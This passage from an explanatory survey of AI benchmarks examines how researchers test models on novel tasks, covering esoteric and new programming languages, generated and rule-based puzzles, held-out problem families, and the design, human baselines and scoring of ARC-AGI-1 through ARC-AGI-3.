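In EsoLang-Bench, the feedback between revisions showed the input and correct output of every test, so a model could in principle have written a program that only printed the six answers. The agents never saw the hidden tests, but they could run any number of small experiments, while the models in EsoLang-Bench could test only complete attempts and revise them at most five times. The agents could also use Python and carry working code from one problem to the next. A library of number-handling functions takes a long time to write and is useful for dozens of problems, so a model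 that has to start each problem afresh has little reason to build one.

The second paper supports one of the first paper's conclusions, that models are much worse at writing these languages directly than at writing Python. The best agents it tested solved only about a third of the Brainfuck problems when they couldn't use generators.

In the agent test, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems by writing the code directly. Only 20 problems are easy, so at least nine of the 29 came from the higher tiers. This contradicts the apparent barrier above the easy tier in EsoLang-Bench, where no model solved a medium problem. Sharma and Chopra described that barrier as algorithmic depth that frontier models could not reach from documentation alone.

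At least some models can learn Whitespace's syntax from a short description, despite the zero score on that language. Three agents solved every Whitespace problem, and even Kimi K2.5 solved 25. Whitespace was the easiest of the four languages for agents, probably because its commands resemble those of an ordinary low-level language once a program handles the invisible characters.

The agents' success is weaker evidence about new languages than it appears. Sharma and colleagues say they do not claim that the languages were absent from the training data, which they could not inspect. Hobbyists have also written compilers that produce Brainfuck, so the strategy may not have been new to the models. The test items were probably new to them, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, the month the first version of the benchmark appeared. But problems such as factorials and prime numbers are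 standard exercises, and the models solved all of them in Python.

An agent that uses Python to generate code in a rare language is doing much the same thing as a model that translates a disguised test back into a language it knows. Banning this closes a loophole if the designer wants to measure fluency in the new notation. But a company with its own internal programming language would probably be happy with an agent that found this workaround.

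The first paper's finding about worked examples also looks specific to its setting. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025) tested models in four other esoteric languages (Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815). They had a model generate solutions, checked these by hand, and added the correct ones to later prompts as examples. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.8% on one set of problems in Pyth, a very compact relative of Python, and from 51% to 65% on the HumanEval problems in Minipy.

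These examples were solutions to similar problems, so they may have supplied part of the method as well as the syntax. Even so, models can gain more than 0.8 points from examples in a rare language, at least when the language is less awkward than Brainfuck.

### New languages for everyday programming

Some languages are rare only because they are new. Gleam, a language for programs that do many things at once, reached its first stable version in March 2024. MoonBit, designed for cloud computing, released its compiler in December 2024. Giagnorio and colleagues counted 2,900 Gleam and 400 MoonBit repositories in July 2025. They translated three sets of Python-style exercises into both languages and compared the models' results with those in seven older languages. The prompt gave the task and the first line of the function, but no manual.

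On the hardest set, the four models scored 59 to 89% in Python and Java, but only 0 to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. On the easier sets, they scored up to 20% in those two languages, partly because some answers look the same in many languages. One problem was to compute the volume of a cube, which takes the same line of code in MoonBit and Java.

Most of the failures in the new languages were syntax errors. They made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as many as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the older languages, syntax errors typically made up less than a tenth of failures, although Java's share was about 30%. The results in the new languages resemble those in Shakespeare and Unlambda, but the new languages were designed to be easy to use.

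The number of repositories only roughly predicts how well models do in a language. Racket, with 22,200 repositories, is far rarer than Python, yet the models solved 28 to 52% of the hardest tasks in it. Three of the four models did better in Lua than in R, although R has nearly twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's greater similarity to Python helped. Someone choosing a language for its rarity should therefore also check how closely it resembles common ones.

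Giagnorio and colleagues continued pretraining two Qwen models on 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. Scores on the hardest tasks rose to about 15%. They passed 25% when the researchers also restored the models' ability to follow instructions, by adding to their weights the difference between the weights of an instruction-tuned model and its base version.

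The models in this study are now old. GPT-4o and o3-mini have training cut-offs in October 2023, before either language had a stable release. Current models have had years of Gleam code to learn from, so the near-zero scores are weak evidence of how they would perform.

Cangjie, which Huawei released in June 2024, shows how quickly a language can stop being new. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Bridging the Knowledge Void* because there was so little public code that even advanced models should have seen little of it. They adapted 155 HumanEval problems to Cangjie and first tested three models without documentation or tools. They then gave the models up to 15 turns to search the official documentation, run pieces of code and check their answers against public tests.

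| Model | No help | Documentation and execution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 81.9% |

Claude's first score is hard to reconcile with the claim of minimal exposure to Cangjie. Claude wrote correct programs for nearly half the problems without a manual, so it had evidently learned much of the language or could guess it from similar ones. Cangjie was probably close to new for the other two models, which gained about 60 points from being able to look things up and test their code.

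Qwen3-Max's score fell from 73.5% to 53.5% when it could not run code, and it fell by the same amount when it could not search the documentation. However, as with the problems in EsoLang-Bench, the models already knew how to solve these exercises in Python, so only the language was unfamiliar.

### FORM and the test without documentation

The language FORM is rare because it serves a small field. Particle physicists have used it since the 1980s to process algebraic expressions with millions or billions of terms. It works by matching patterns and replacing them, and it lacks many functions that programmers might expect. To differentiate an expression, for example, a user has to write the rules for differentiation.

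In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) asked models to write FORM programs without giving them documentation. On 100 tasks with open-ended instructions, no model produced a program that ran. Four models also scored zero on 44 tasks from a tutorial. Chargeishvili concludes that FORM appears barely or not at all in the models' training data and calls it a "true zero-shot language".

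Results on a third set of 32 longer, self-contained tasks contradict that. GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model, completed 46.9% of them without documentation, based on a model's grading of the answers. Chargeishvili then checked 22 of these tasks by running the code and comparing the output with the correct result. The three strongest models had solved 7, 8 and 9 of them, which they could not have done without having learned some FORM.

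Chargeishvili attributes the difference to the tasks, since the third set is closer to general symbolic programming and the other two depend more on FORM's own idioms. That is plausible, and if so, the zeros reflect unfamiliarity with particular parts of the language. A designer who used only the first two sets would have wrongly concluded that the models didn't know FORM at all.

Documentation greatly helped in getting programs to run. With the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide in the prompt, GLM-5.3 produced programs that ran for 65% of the 100 open-ended tasks. On the 89 tasks where a comparison was possible, only 5.6% of its answers matched the reference result. This figure understates how many of the programs were reasonable, because many of the instructions were too vague to have a single right answer. On 664 fully specified tasks, the best large model, GLM-5.2, gave the correct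 output 75.5% of the time.

Chargeishvili also trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on 4,633 examples of FORM code and questions about the language. A larger model had generated the code, and the programs had been confirmed to run in FORM. Training took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. The small model's score on the 664 tasks without documentation rose from 0 to 97.7%.

Much of that gain depended on the test's similarity to the training data. The same automated process produced both the 664 tasks and similar training examples, though no instruction appeared in both. The trained model solved 6 of 41 tutorial tasks from outside that process, while GLM-5.2 with documentation solved 9.

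## Generating new puzzles and holding out whole families

The tests with rare programming languages mostly used standard exercises. To make the problems themselves new, a designer can either generate new instances of a known puzzle or invent a puzzle with new rules. A program can generate new instances, such as Sudoku grids, in seconds and almost without limit. Inventing a puzzle takes much more work, and it is harder to verify that the puzzle is new.

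### A generator and a checker

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, generate fresh instances of 44 known tasks with 117 variations, from adding up lists of numbers to Sudoku. Each task has a generator and a checker. The generator takes settings, such as the number of empty cells, and a seed, which is a number that fixes the program's random choices. The same settings and seed always produce the same puzzle. For Sudoku, the process is roughly as follows:

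1. The generator rearranges a completed grid, for example by swapping all the 3s with all the 7s.
2. It empties between 30 and 50 cells.
3. A solver finds every valid way to fill them.
4. When the model answers, the checker accepts any solution the solver found.

The last step matters most for puzzles with several solutions. In N-Queens, for example, the solver must place n queens on an n×n chessboard so that none attacks another. A checker with only one stored answer would mark other correct placements wrong.

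Earlier benchmarks also used programs to generate questions. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8k word problems into templates so that a program can change the names and numbers. In 2025, Huang and colleagues released ThinkBench, which creates altered versions of reasoning tasks. Srivastava and colleagues object that ThinkBench doesn't guarantee that every generated question has a well-defined answer.

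### What a huge number of instances guarantees

Srivastava and colleagues put the number of possible instances at over 10¹⁵ for each task. Suppose a model's training data held a billion distinct instances of one task, and the generator is equally likely to produce any of the 10¹⁵. The chance that a fresh instance was in the training data is then at most

10⁹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. For a test with 1,000 questions, the chance that even one was in the training data is at most one in a thousand. Memorised answers therefore can't explain a high score. But a model that has trained on a billion Sudokus knows Sudoku about as well as training can teach it, so the family is not new at all.

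The calculation also depends on counting instances properly. For the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, Srivastava and colleagues count over 10¹⁸ instances by varying the number of discs from 3 to 12, their starting positions and the letters that label the pegs. But there are only 797,148 legal ways to arrange 3 to 12 discs on three pegs, so much of the count must come from changes that leave the puzzle the same, such as new labels. Three discs have only 27 arrangements, and if the generator chooses the number of discs first, it will produce these tiny puzzles often, however many instances exist.

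All the published results use seed 42 and the generator is public, so anyone can reproduce the exact questions, including a developer who wants to train on them. An evaluator who wants fresh instances has to pick a new seed.

### Scores with and without tools

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models. GPT-5 had the highest average, scoring 97% on easy tasks, 82% on medium and 72% on hard. They then compared several models with and without tools. The table gives the average percentage correct across the three difficulty levels.

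| Model | No tools | Code execution | Code, calculator and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 57.7 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1 | 71.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.1 | 80.8 | 83.2 |

The main leaderboard compares GPT-5 with tools to GPT-OSS-120B without them. Srivastava and colleagues conclude from it that the best proprietary models are well ahead of the best open ones. But GPT-OSS-120B leads by 9 points when neither model has tools, and the two score almost the same when both do.

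GPT-5-nano's last score is hard to explain because adding a calculator and web search to code execution raised its average by 24 points, while a calculator alone raised it by about 6 and web search alone by less than 1.

Web search barely helped any model, which fits the claim that the answers aren't online. Code execution helped a lot, because standard programs solve most of these tasks. On 9×9 Sudoku, it raised GPT-5's score from 12% to 67%. These are 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's best models would do.

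To test how well the benchmark resists deliberate training, Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 problems generated from a different seed. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved its average score from 36% to 57%, but reached only 29% on the hard tasks. The researchers consider this legitimate learning because the model had to learn methods rather than answers. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill at these 44 tasks, but not if the aim is to predict performance on unfamiliar problem families.

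### Writing new rules into the prompt

In *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the role of prior knowledge by stating a newly defined rule in each prompt. They wrote 125 rules, 25 in each of five categories, with ten questions per rule. One rule defines a * b as a/b + 2 if a is a multiple of b, as b/a + 2 if b is a multiple of a, and as 24 otherwise. Under this rule, 12 * 4 is 5 and 12 * 5 is 24.

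The best model, o1-preview, scored 72.9%, and GPT-4o scored 58.0%. Ma and colleagues also gave models the questions without the rules, either alone or with three solved examples. The table gives GPT-4o's percentage correct.

| Category | Rule stated | No rule | No rule, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86.0 | 12.8 | 24.8 |
| Logic | 52.4 | 27.2 | 43.2 |
| Ciphers | 42.8 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
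| Puzzles | 16.8 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| Counterfactual stories | 92.0 | 9.2 | 60.4 |

Ma and colleagues want questions that a model is far more likely to answer correctly from the rule than from background knowledge. The cipher and story questions both meet this condition easily. The story questions are set in worlds from films, games and television. When GPT-4o wasn't given the story's rules, it gave the real-world answer 82% of the time.

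The puzzle category doesn't meet the condition. GPT-4o solved only ten more of the category's 250 questions with the rule than without it, probably because it had already learned many of the rules. Ma and colleagues took the puzzles from two puzzle websites, and one of their printed examples is an ordinary word ladder, in which the solver turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time. Some of the operations are also just familiar ones with a new symbol, such as a ◇ b for a to the power of b. The rules therefore range from new notation to new combinations of known steps, and few define a whole new family.

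### Making the model discover the rules

Several benchmarks from 2026 use invented games with hidden rules. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents games in which the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. The rules determine which paths are valid, and after a wrong attempt the game highlights the cells that broke a rule. The board appears as text, so models don't have to interpret an image.

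Ning and colleagues built most of the games with a largely automated process. It writes two independent programs for each proposed rule and checks that both identify the same paths as valid. It also checks that removing the rule would allow more paths, and that the rule differs from those already in the collection. The researchers acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee a rule is absent from pretraining data.

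The private test has 17 games with 20 levels each. Claude Fable 5, the best of 18 models on the early levels, solved 24% of all levels without being able to run code. In a separate test on eight public games, Ning and colleagues told two models the rules. Their score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people needed, and matching people earns 100. On the first five levels, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 59.9 to 97.8, while general advice of the same length raised it only to 63.6. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, went from 8.0 to 10.1, so it had trouble even when it knew the rules.

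*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 70 rule-discovery games. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 games without the rules and 69 with them. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, beat 50 without the rules. Both results suggest that strong models in 2026 can usually follow new rules if someone states them and the steps are manageable, but have much more trouble finding the rules themselves.

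Invented games can also test whether scores carry over to new rules. *GENSTRAT* (2026) describes a test with 50 computer-generated betting card games. The researchers used each model's results to predict its strength on ten new games from the same generator, and fixed the predictions before any model played them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.96. On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was still 0.83.

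This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the particular 50 games. It can't be used to measure how much performance drops on new games, because the ranking stays the same if every model gets worse by a similar amount. Generally stronger models would also tend to rank higher on both sets.

### Matching the test to the training

A designer who controls some of a model's training can hold out a family, which means keeping it out of the training and using it only for testing. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built matched sets of training and test problems in this way for mathematics. They wrote 40 problem templates in six areas, from arithmetic to logic puzzles, and each template exercises one main strategy. The test problems differ from the training problems in one of three ways:

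| What is new | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instance | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Combined skills | Find the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961; find the real roots of a cubic polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| New strategy | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c |

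In the second test problem, the polynomials factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. In the third, the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, because there are 3ⁿ words of n letters and three of them would need n copies of one letter. Counting this way is easier than listing cases by how often each letter appears, which gets very long as n grows.

Sun and colleagues first tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training. All four scored close to 100% on the simplest problems and fell towards zero as the problems got more complex. The main experiment used reward-based training on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, with 1,000 problems in each setting. The two models behaved similarly, and the results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

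The gains on harder instances varied a lot. Training on easy logic-grid puzzles raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 91% on puzzles of the same difficulty, and it reached 83% on harder ones. In geometry, the model gained 31 points at the trained difficulty but only 8 on harder problems. It stayed at 3% on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, even after training on every easier level.

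When the test combined two skills, the model usually gained less than 6 points, although it had improved at each skill separately. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 69% on one geometry skill, but only from 6% to 16% on matching letter patterns. A model that still fails at a skill on its own can't be expected to combine it with another, so failures in pairings that include that skill are weak evidence of how well the model combines skills. Sun and colleagues also report gains of 7.5 to 15 points for some pairings in follow-up tests.

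Accuracy often stayed at 0% on problems that needed a new strategy. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but there the model had used the old strategy on test problems simple enough for that strategy to work. On matrix-rank problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind and lowered it from 70% to 40% on the new kind.

The model already solved 70% of these supposedly new problems before the extra training, presumably because it had learned a suitable strategy in earlier training. Sun and colleagues controlled the 1,000 practice problems but not Qwen's pretraining, and the strategy, counting everything and subtracting the exceptions, is a standard textbook method. OMEGA therefore measures how much practice on one kind of problem improves a model's performance on another, but it can't establish that a strategy was new to the model.

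### Why the training families have to be known

In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) removed this uncertainty by training a very small puzzle-solving network from scratch. Their puzzles use a 6×6 grid in which every row and column contains the numbers 1 to 6 once. Each puzzle also follows two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. For example, one rule requires each number in a column to be 3 more than its neighbour in another column, wrapping around from 6 to 1.

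They trained separate versions of the network with different information about the extra rules. One version received a short code for each rule, another received two solved grids, and a third received nothing. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each version solved completely.

| What was new in the test | Rules described | Two solved grids | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the grid | 99.2 | 95.2 | 60.5 |
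| The combination of rules | 98.5 | 95.4 | 65.4 |
| Pairs of rules that never occurred together in training | 67.6 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
| A link between two columns, with other column links in training | 79.0 | 90.8 | 56.7 |
| The same link, with no column links in training | 34.6 | 65.0 | 52.1 |

The last two rows use the same test puzzles and the same held-out rules, and in both cases the network had never trained on those rules. Yet its score with described rules was 79.0% when the training included links between other columns, and 34.6% when it included only links between rows. The second score was lower than the score with no information, apparently because the network had learned to rely on descriptions and misapplied one it couldn't interpret.

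A held-out family is therefore informative only if the designer knows what else the model trained on. If a closed model solves an invented puzzle, it may have generalised a long way, or it may have trained on a hundred puzzles that each differ from the invented one in a single detail. The network in this experiment has only about a million parameters and isn't a language model, so the size of the effect may be quite different in large models, but the same ambiguity applies to them.

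Ning and colleagues ran a partly controlled version of this experiment. They gave Qwen3.8-27B reward-based training on 22 of their path-drawing games and tested it on games with other rules. It improved on new combinations of the trained rules and on kinds of rules that the training games lacked. On the private test, it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67 before training. This result is more encouraging than OMEGA's, though the model still failed over 90% of the levels. Part of the gain may have come from practice with the board and controls, which are the same in every game.

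### Judging whether two puzzles belong to one family

To hold out a family, a designer also has to decide where it ends. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of 360 games in which no two have identical positions, moves or payoffs. This removes exact copies, but it's too weak a test for families, since 4×4 and 9×9 Sudoku would count as different games. A designer can make a more careful comparison in four steps:

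1. Remove the story, names and symbols from both puzzles. Write down what the solver controls, what the rules allow and what counts as a solution.
2. Look for a relabelling that turns one puzzle into the other, allowing for a change of size.
3. Write a program that solves the first puzzle and see how much of it has to change to solve the second. This is a rough, practical version of Chollet's comparison of program lengths.
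4. Train a small model on the first puzzle only, using fully known data, and test it on the second. Compare it with the same model before that training.

Two puzzles belong to the same family if relabelling turns one into the other and a program that solves the first needs only new inputs to solve the second. They probably belong to different families if the second needs a different method and practice on the first doesn't help with it. Many pairs fall in between. For example, adding a rule to Sudoku that equal digits can't be a knight's move apart changes one condition in the solver, so the result is better described as a variant than as a new family.

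Two puzzles may be the same under a relabelling that nobody has noticed. In one game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, though it looks like arithmetic. If the players write the numbers in a 3×3 magic square, the winning sets are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals.

The third step depends on the program the designer starts with. A general constraint solver handles both Sudoku and N-Queens once someone enters the rules, so by that standard they belong to one family, but a program built on Sudoku techniques would be useless for N-Queens. Problems can also share rules but call for different strategies, as OMEGA's word-counting problems do. If a family requires both rules and methods to match, these problems belong to separate families, but a designer who compared only the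 rules would group them together.

The training step gives the most direct evidence, but its result depends on the model and the amount of practice. A small model may fail to transfer a method that a larger one would transfer easily. A model may also improve on the second puzzle only because the two puzzles share a layout or an answer format. Practice on an unrelated puzzle with the same layout and answer format would help separate that effect from the effect of a shared method.

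## Designing unfamiliar tasks by hand, from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

People invent every ARC-AGI task by hand, each with its own rule, instead of using a puzzle generator. Anyone who has a generator can produce practice puzzles from the same families as the test. François Chollet released the first version in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released the second in 2025 and the third in 2026.

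### Grid puzzles with withheld tasks

A task in ARC-AGI-1 gives the solver a few pairs of grids, typically three. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find that rule and apply it to a test grid, with two attempts. Grids measure up to 30×30, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models usually receive as digits. A very small task might look like this, with a dot for each 0:

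```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
. 3 .    . 3 .       . . .    . . .       . . .
. . . →  . 3 .       . . . →  . . .       . . 6 →  ?
. . .    . 3 .       6 . .    6 6 6       . . .
```

A 3 spreads along its column and a 6 along its row, so the answer has 6s all the way across the middle.

The rules use only what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls Core Knowledge. This covers ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as objects, inside and outside, and small whole numbers. Solvers need no language or facts about the world.

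The Foundation publishes some tasks to teach the format and takes official scores from tasks it withholds. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules harder, and it has two withheld sets of 120 tasks each. The Foundation sends the semi-private set to commercial models over the internet, so their developers could in principle keep copies. It reserves the fully private set for the final scoring of its contests, where programs run offline. A model can't recall the answer to a task that has never left the Foundation. It also can't reuse a memorised solution to another task, because each task has its own rule, but the public and private tasks do look alike.

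Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation kept only tasks that at least two testers had solved, and it describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person scores lower. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the human baseline at around 50% and suggests this may be partly because some very hard tasks were kept. If only one person in nine can solve a task, a group of nine testers will still include at least two solvers about 26% of the time.

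Computers took a long time to do well on ARC-AGI tasks. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best score was 53.5%, from a method that retrains a network on the examples in each test task before answering. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Commercial models improved similarly. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

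### The colour code

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) published a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as it worked on one of these tasks: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. In the official display of ARC tasks, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even randomly assigning ARC's ten colours to the ten digits would match both digits only once in 90 tries. The usual colour code for computer terminals doesn't explain the match either, because its 3 is yellow and its 6 is cyan. Gemini had evidently learned ARC's palette in training and recognised the format from the digits alone.

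The line is much weaker evidence about the score. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help a model find the rule of a new task, and it doesn't suggest that any private task leaked. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with much discussion and code, so a model could learn the palette from ordinary web pages. It could also have trained on the public tasks, which the Foundation released for that purpose, or on imitations of them. Only training on huge numbers of imitations would make the private tasks much more familiar. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity helps models on ARC, but say they can't measure how much or tell whether developers intended it.

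ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI told the Foundation it had trained o3-preview, an early reasoning model, on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

A designer could measure part of the effect by replacing the ten digits with unusual symbols and comparing scores. This would remove the recognisable code, but the model would still benefit from having been trained on similar rules.

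Some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles can be solved without any earlier training. CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that Chollet and colleagues describe, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, so no other puzzle can have contaminated it. It has 76,000 parameters, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu built suitable assumptions about grids into the network, so it still has prior knowledge in Chollet's sense.

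### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3 the Foundation switched to short computer games and set up its own studio to make them. The player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning.

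The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes strict limits on game content. Designers may use objects, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and characters that pursue goals, but not letters, digits, pictures of real things, or conventions such as green for "go". The games' names are kept secret because they might hint at the goal, so the public knows the games by codes such as ls20.

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To catch levels that can be beaten by luck, a program plays every game at random for up to a million steps. The designers' limit is for random play to beat a level once in 10,000 tries, though they tolerate a higher rate in first levels. For example, random play beats the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

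| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstrating the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Scoring commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The annual contest |

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The Foundation also followed its own advice by making the two groups different, giving the private games a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public ones.

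The private games are also harder for both people and models, so a drop from public to private scores reflects the games' extra difficulty as well as their novelty. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a drop for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% on the public games to 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Scoring relative to human players corrects for some of the extra difficulty, but not necessarily all of it.

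### When two games are too similar

As a practical test of whether a new game was really new, the designers asked whether one program could solve both it and another game while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If so, they regarded the games as probably too similar. For example, if the separate programs have 400 and 600 lines, a single program of 500 lines or fewer that solves both games would suggest that they are too similar.

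This is a usable version of Chollet's comparison of program lengths, but the threshold is very lenient. Two games would pass as distinct even if their solvers shared 900 lines of code and each had only 100 lines of its own. The two solvers total 2,000 lines, while a combined program would need 1,100 (the shared 900 plus both sets of 100), which is only 45% shorter.

Merging the shared code saves at most half, and exactly half only when neither game needs any code of its own. A combined program can save more if it uses a neater method than the separate programs did, which is possible because people rarely write the shortest program. Still, the test will mostly catch near-copies. A stricter designer might reject a pair at a 25% saving, which in this example would mean that half of each solver is shared.

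The comparison also covers only games within the collection. ARC-AGI-3 depends on its designers to know existing video games and try to avoid resembling them.

### Testing the games on people

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants had no special training and received no instructions for the games. Each person tried about nine games, once each, in a 90-minute session. They were paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they beat. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The researchers excluded the sessions of people who rushed through many games with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus.

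Ten people tried each game. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level, though the Foundation reports that six or more people completed many of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, "humans can solve 100%" means that some people beat each game. A game that one person in ten can beat has about a 26% chance of meeting the threshold.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores how efficiently a model learns each game, which it measures by the number of actions the model takes. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it and takes the middle one as its human baseline, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. The model's score for the level is the human's number of actions divided by its own, squared. If the human baseline is 10 actions:

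| Model's actions | Calculation | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10/10)² | 100% |
| 14 | (10/14)² | 51% |
| 20 | (10/20)² | 25% |
| 50 | (10/50)² | 4% |
| 100 | (10/100)² | 1% |

The last row is the paper's example, but it can't occur in official tests of commercial models. To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that needs 100 actions scores zero on that level.

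Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The paper uses five levels to illustrate its formula, although it requires at least six per game. The total score is the average over all games.

A model can also beat the human baseline, and here the paper contradicts itself. Its formula for a level is

score = min(1.15, human actions / model actions)².

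This caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so the highest possible level score is 1.15² = 1.3225, or 132%. The accompanying text gives the range of level scores as 0% to 115%, which would require squaring the ratio before capping it. ARC Prize's changelog for the test gives the cap as "1.15x human baseline", which fits either reading.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because a game's score is capped at 100% and extra credit on one level can only make up for slow play on another. Suppose a model uses 15% fewer actions than the human baseline on the first four of five levels. On the last level, it could use 68% more actions than the baseline under the formula and still score 100% for the game, but only about 20% more under the text.

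Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's performance, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under these rules, one lucky run could set the standard for a level, and one mediocre level pulled down the result of someone who had otherwise played well.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that the scoring gives humans 100% by definition, penalizes anything worse so heavily that the result is almost binary, and can't measure superhuman play. The first and last points are right, but squaring had little to do with the tiny scores at release. Since a model must stop at five times the human action count, every level it completes earns at least 4%. A model that scored 0.5% therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight, and would have scored at most 2.5% without squaring.

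### Scores at release and the first failures

When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, so neither beat the earlier high of 0.5%.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. Foundation staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common failures.

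Models often identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotates a container and by its sixth that another pours or dips paint. It never formed the plan of rotating the container and then dipping it to copy the target pattern.

Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout. In other runs, models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban. They inferred a full set of rules from a superficial resemblance, then used their actions to test rules that didn't apply. Familiar material lowered the score here, much as the usual meaning of "+" misled models in the tests with swapped operators.

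Finally, a model could win a level without correctly inferring its rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 beat the first level in 37 actions while working from the false premise that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

GPT-5.5's reasoning is hidden in the standard test, so the analysis of that model uses a special mode that prompted it for explanations. That mode may have somewhat changed how it played.

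### What a custom harness can do

A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory and tools. ARC-AGI-3's official harness is minimal. The model gets a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and should try to win, and the text of each reply carries over to the next turn.

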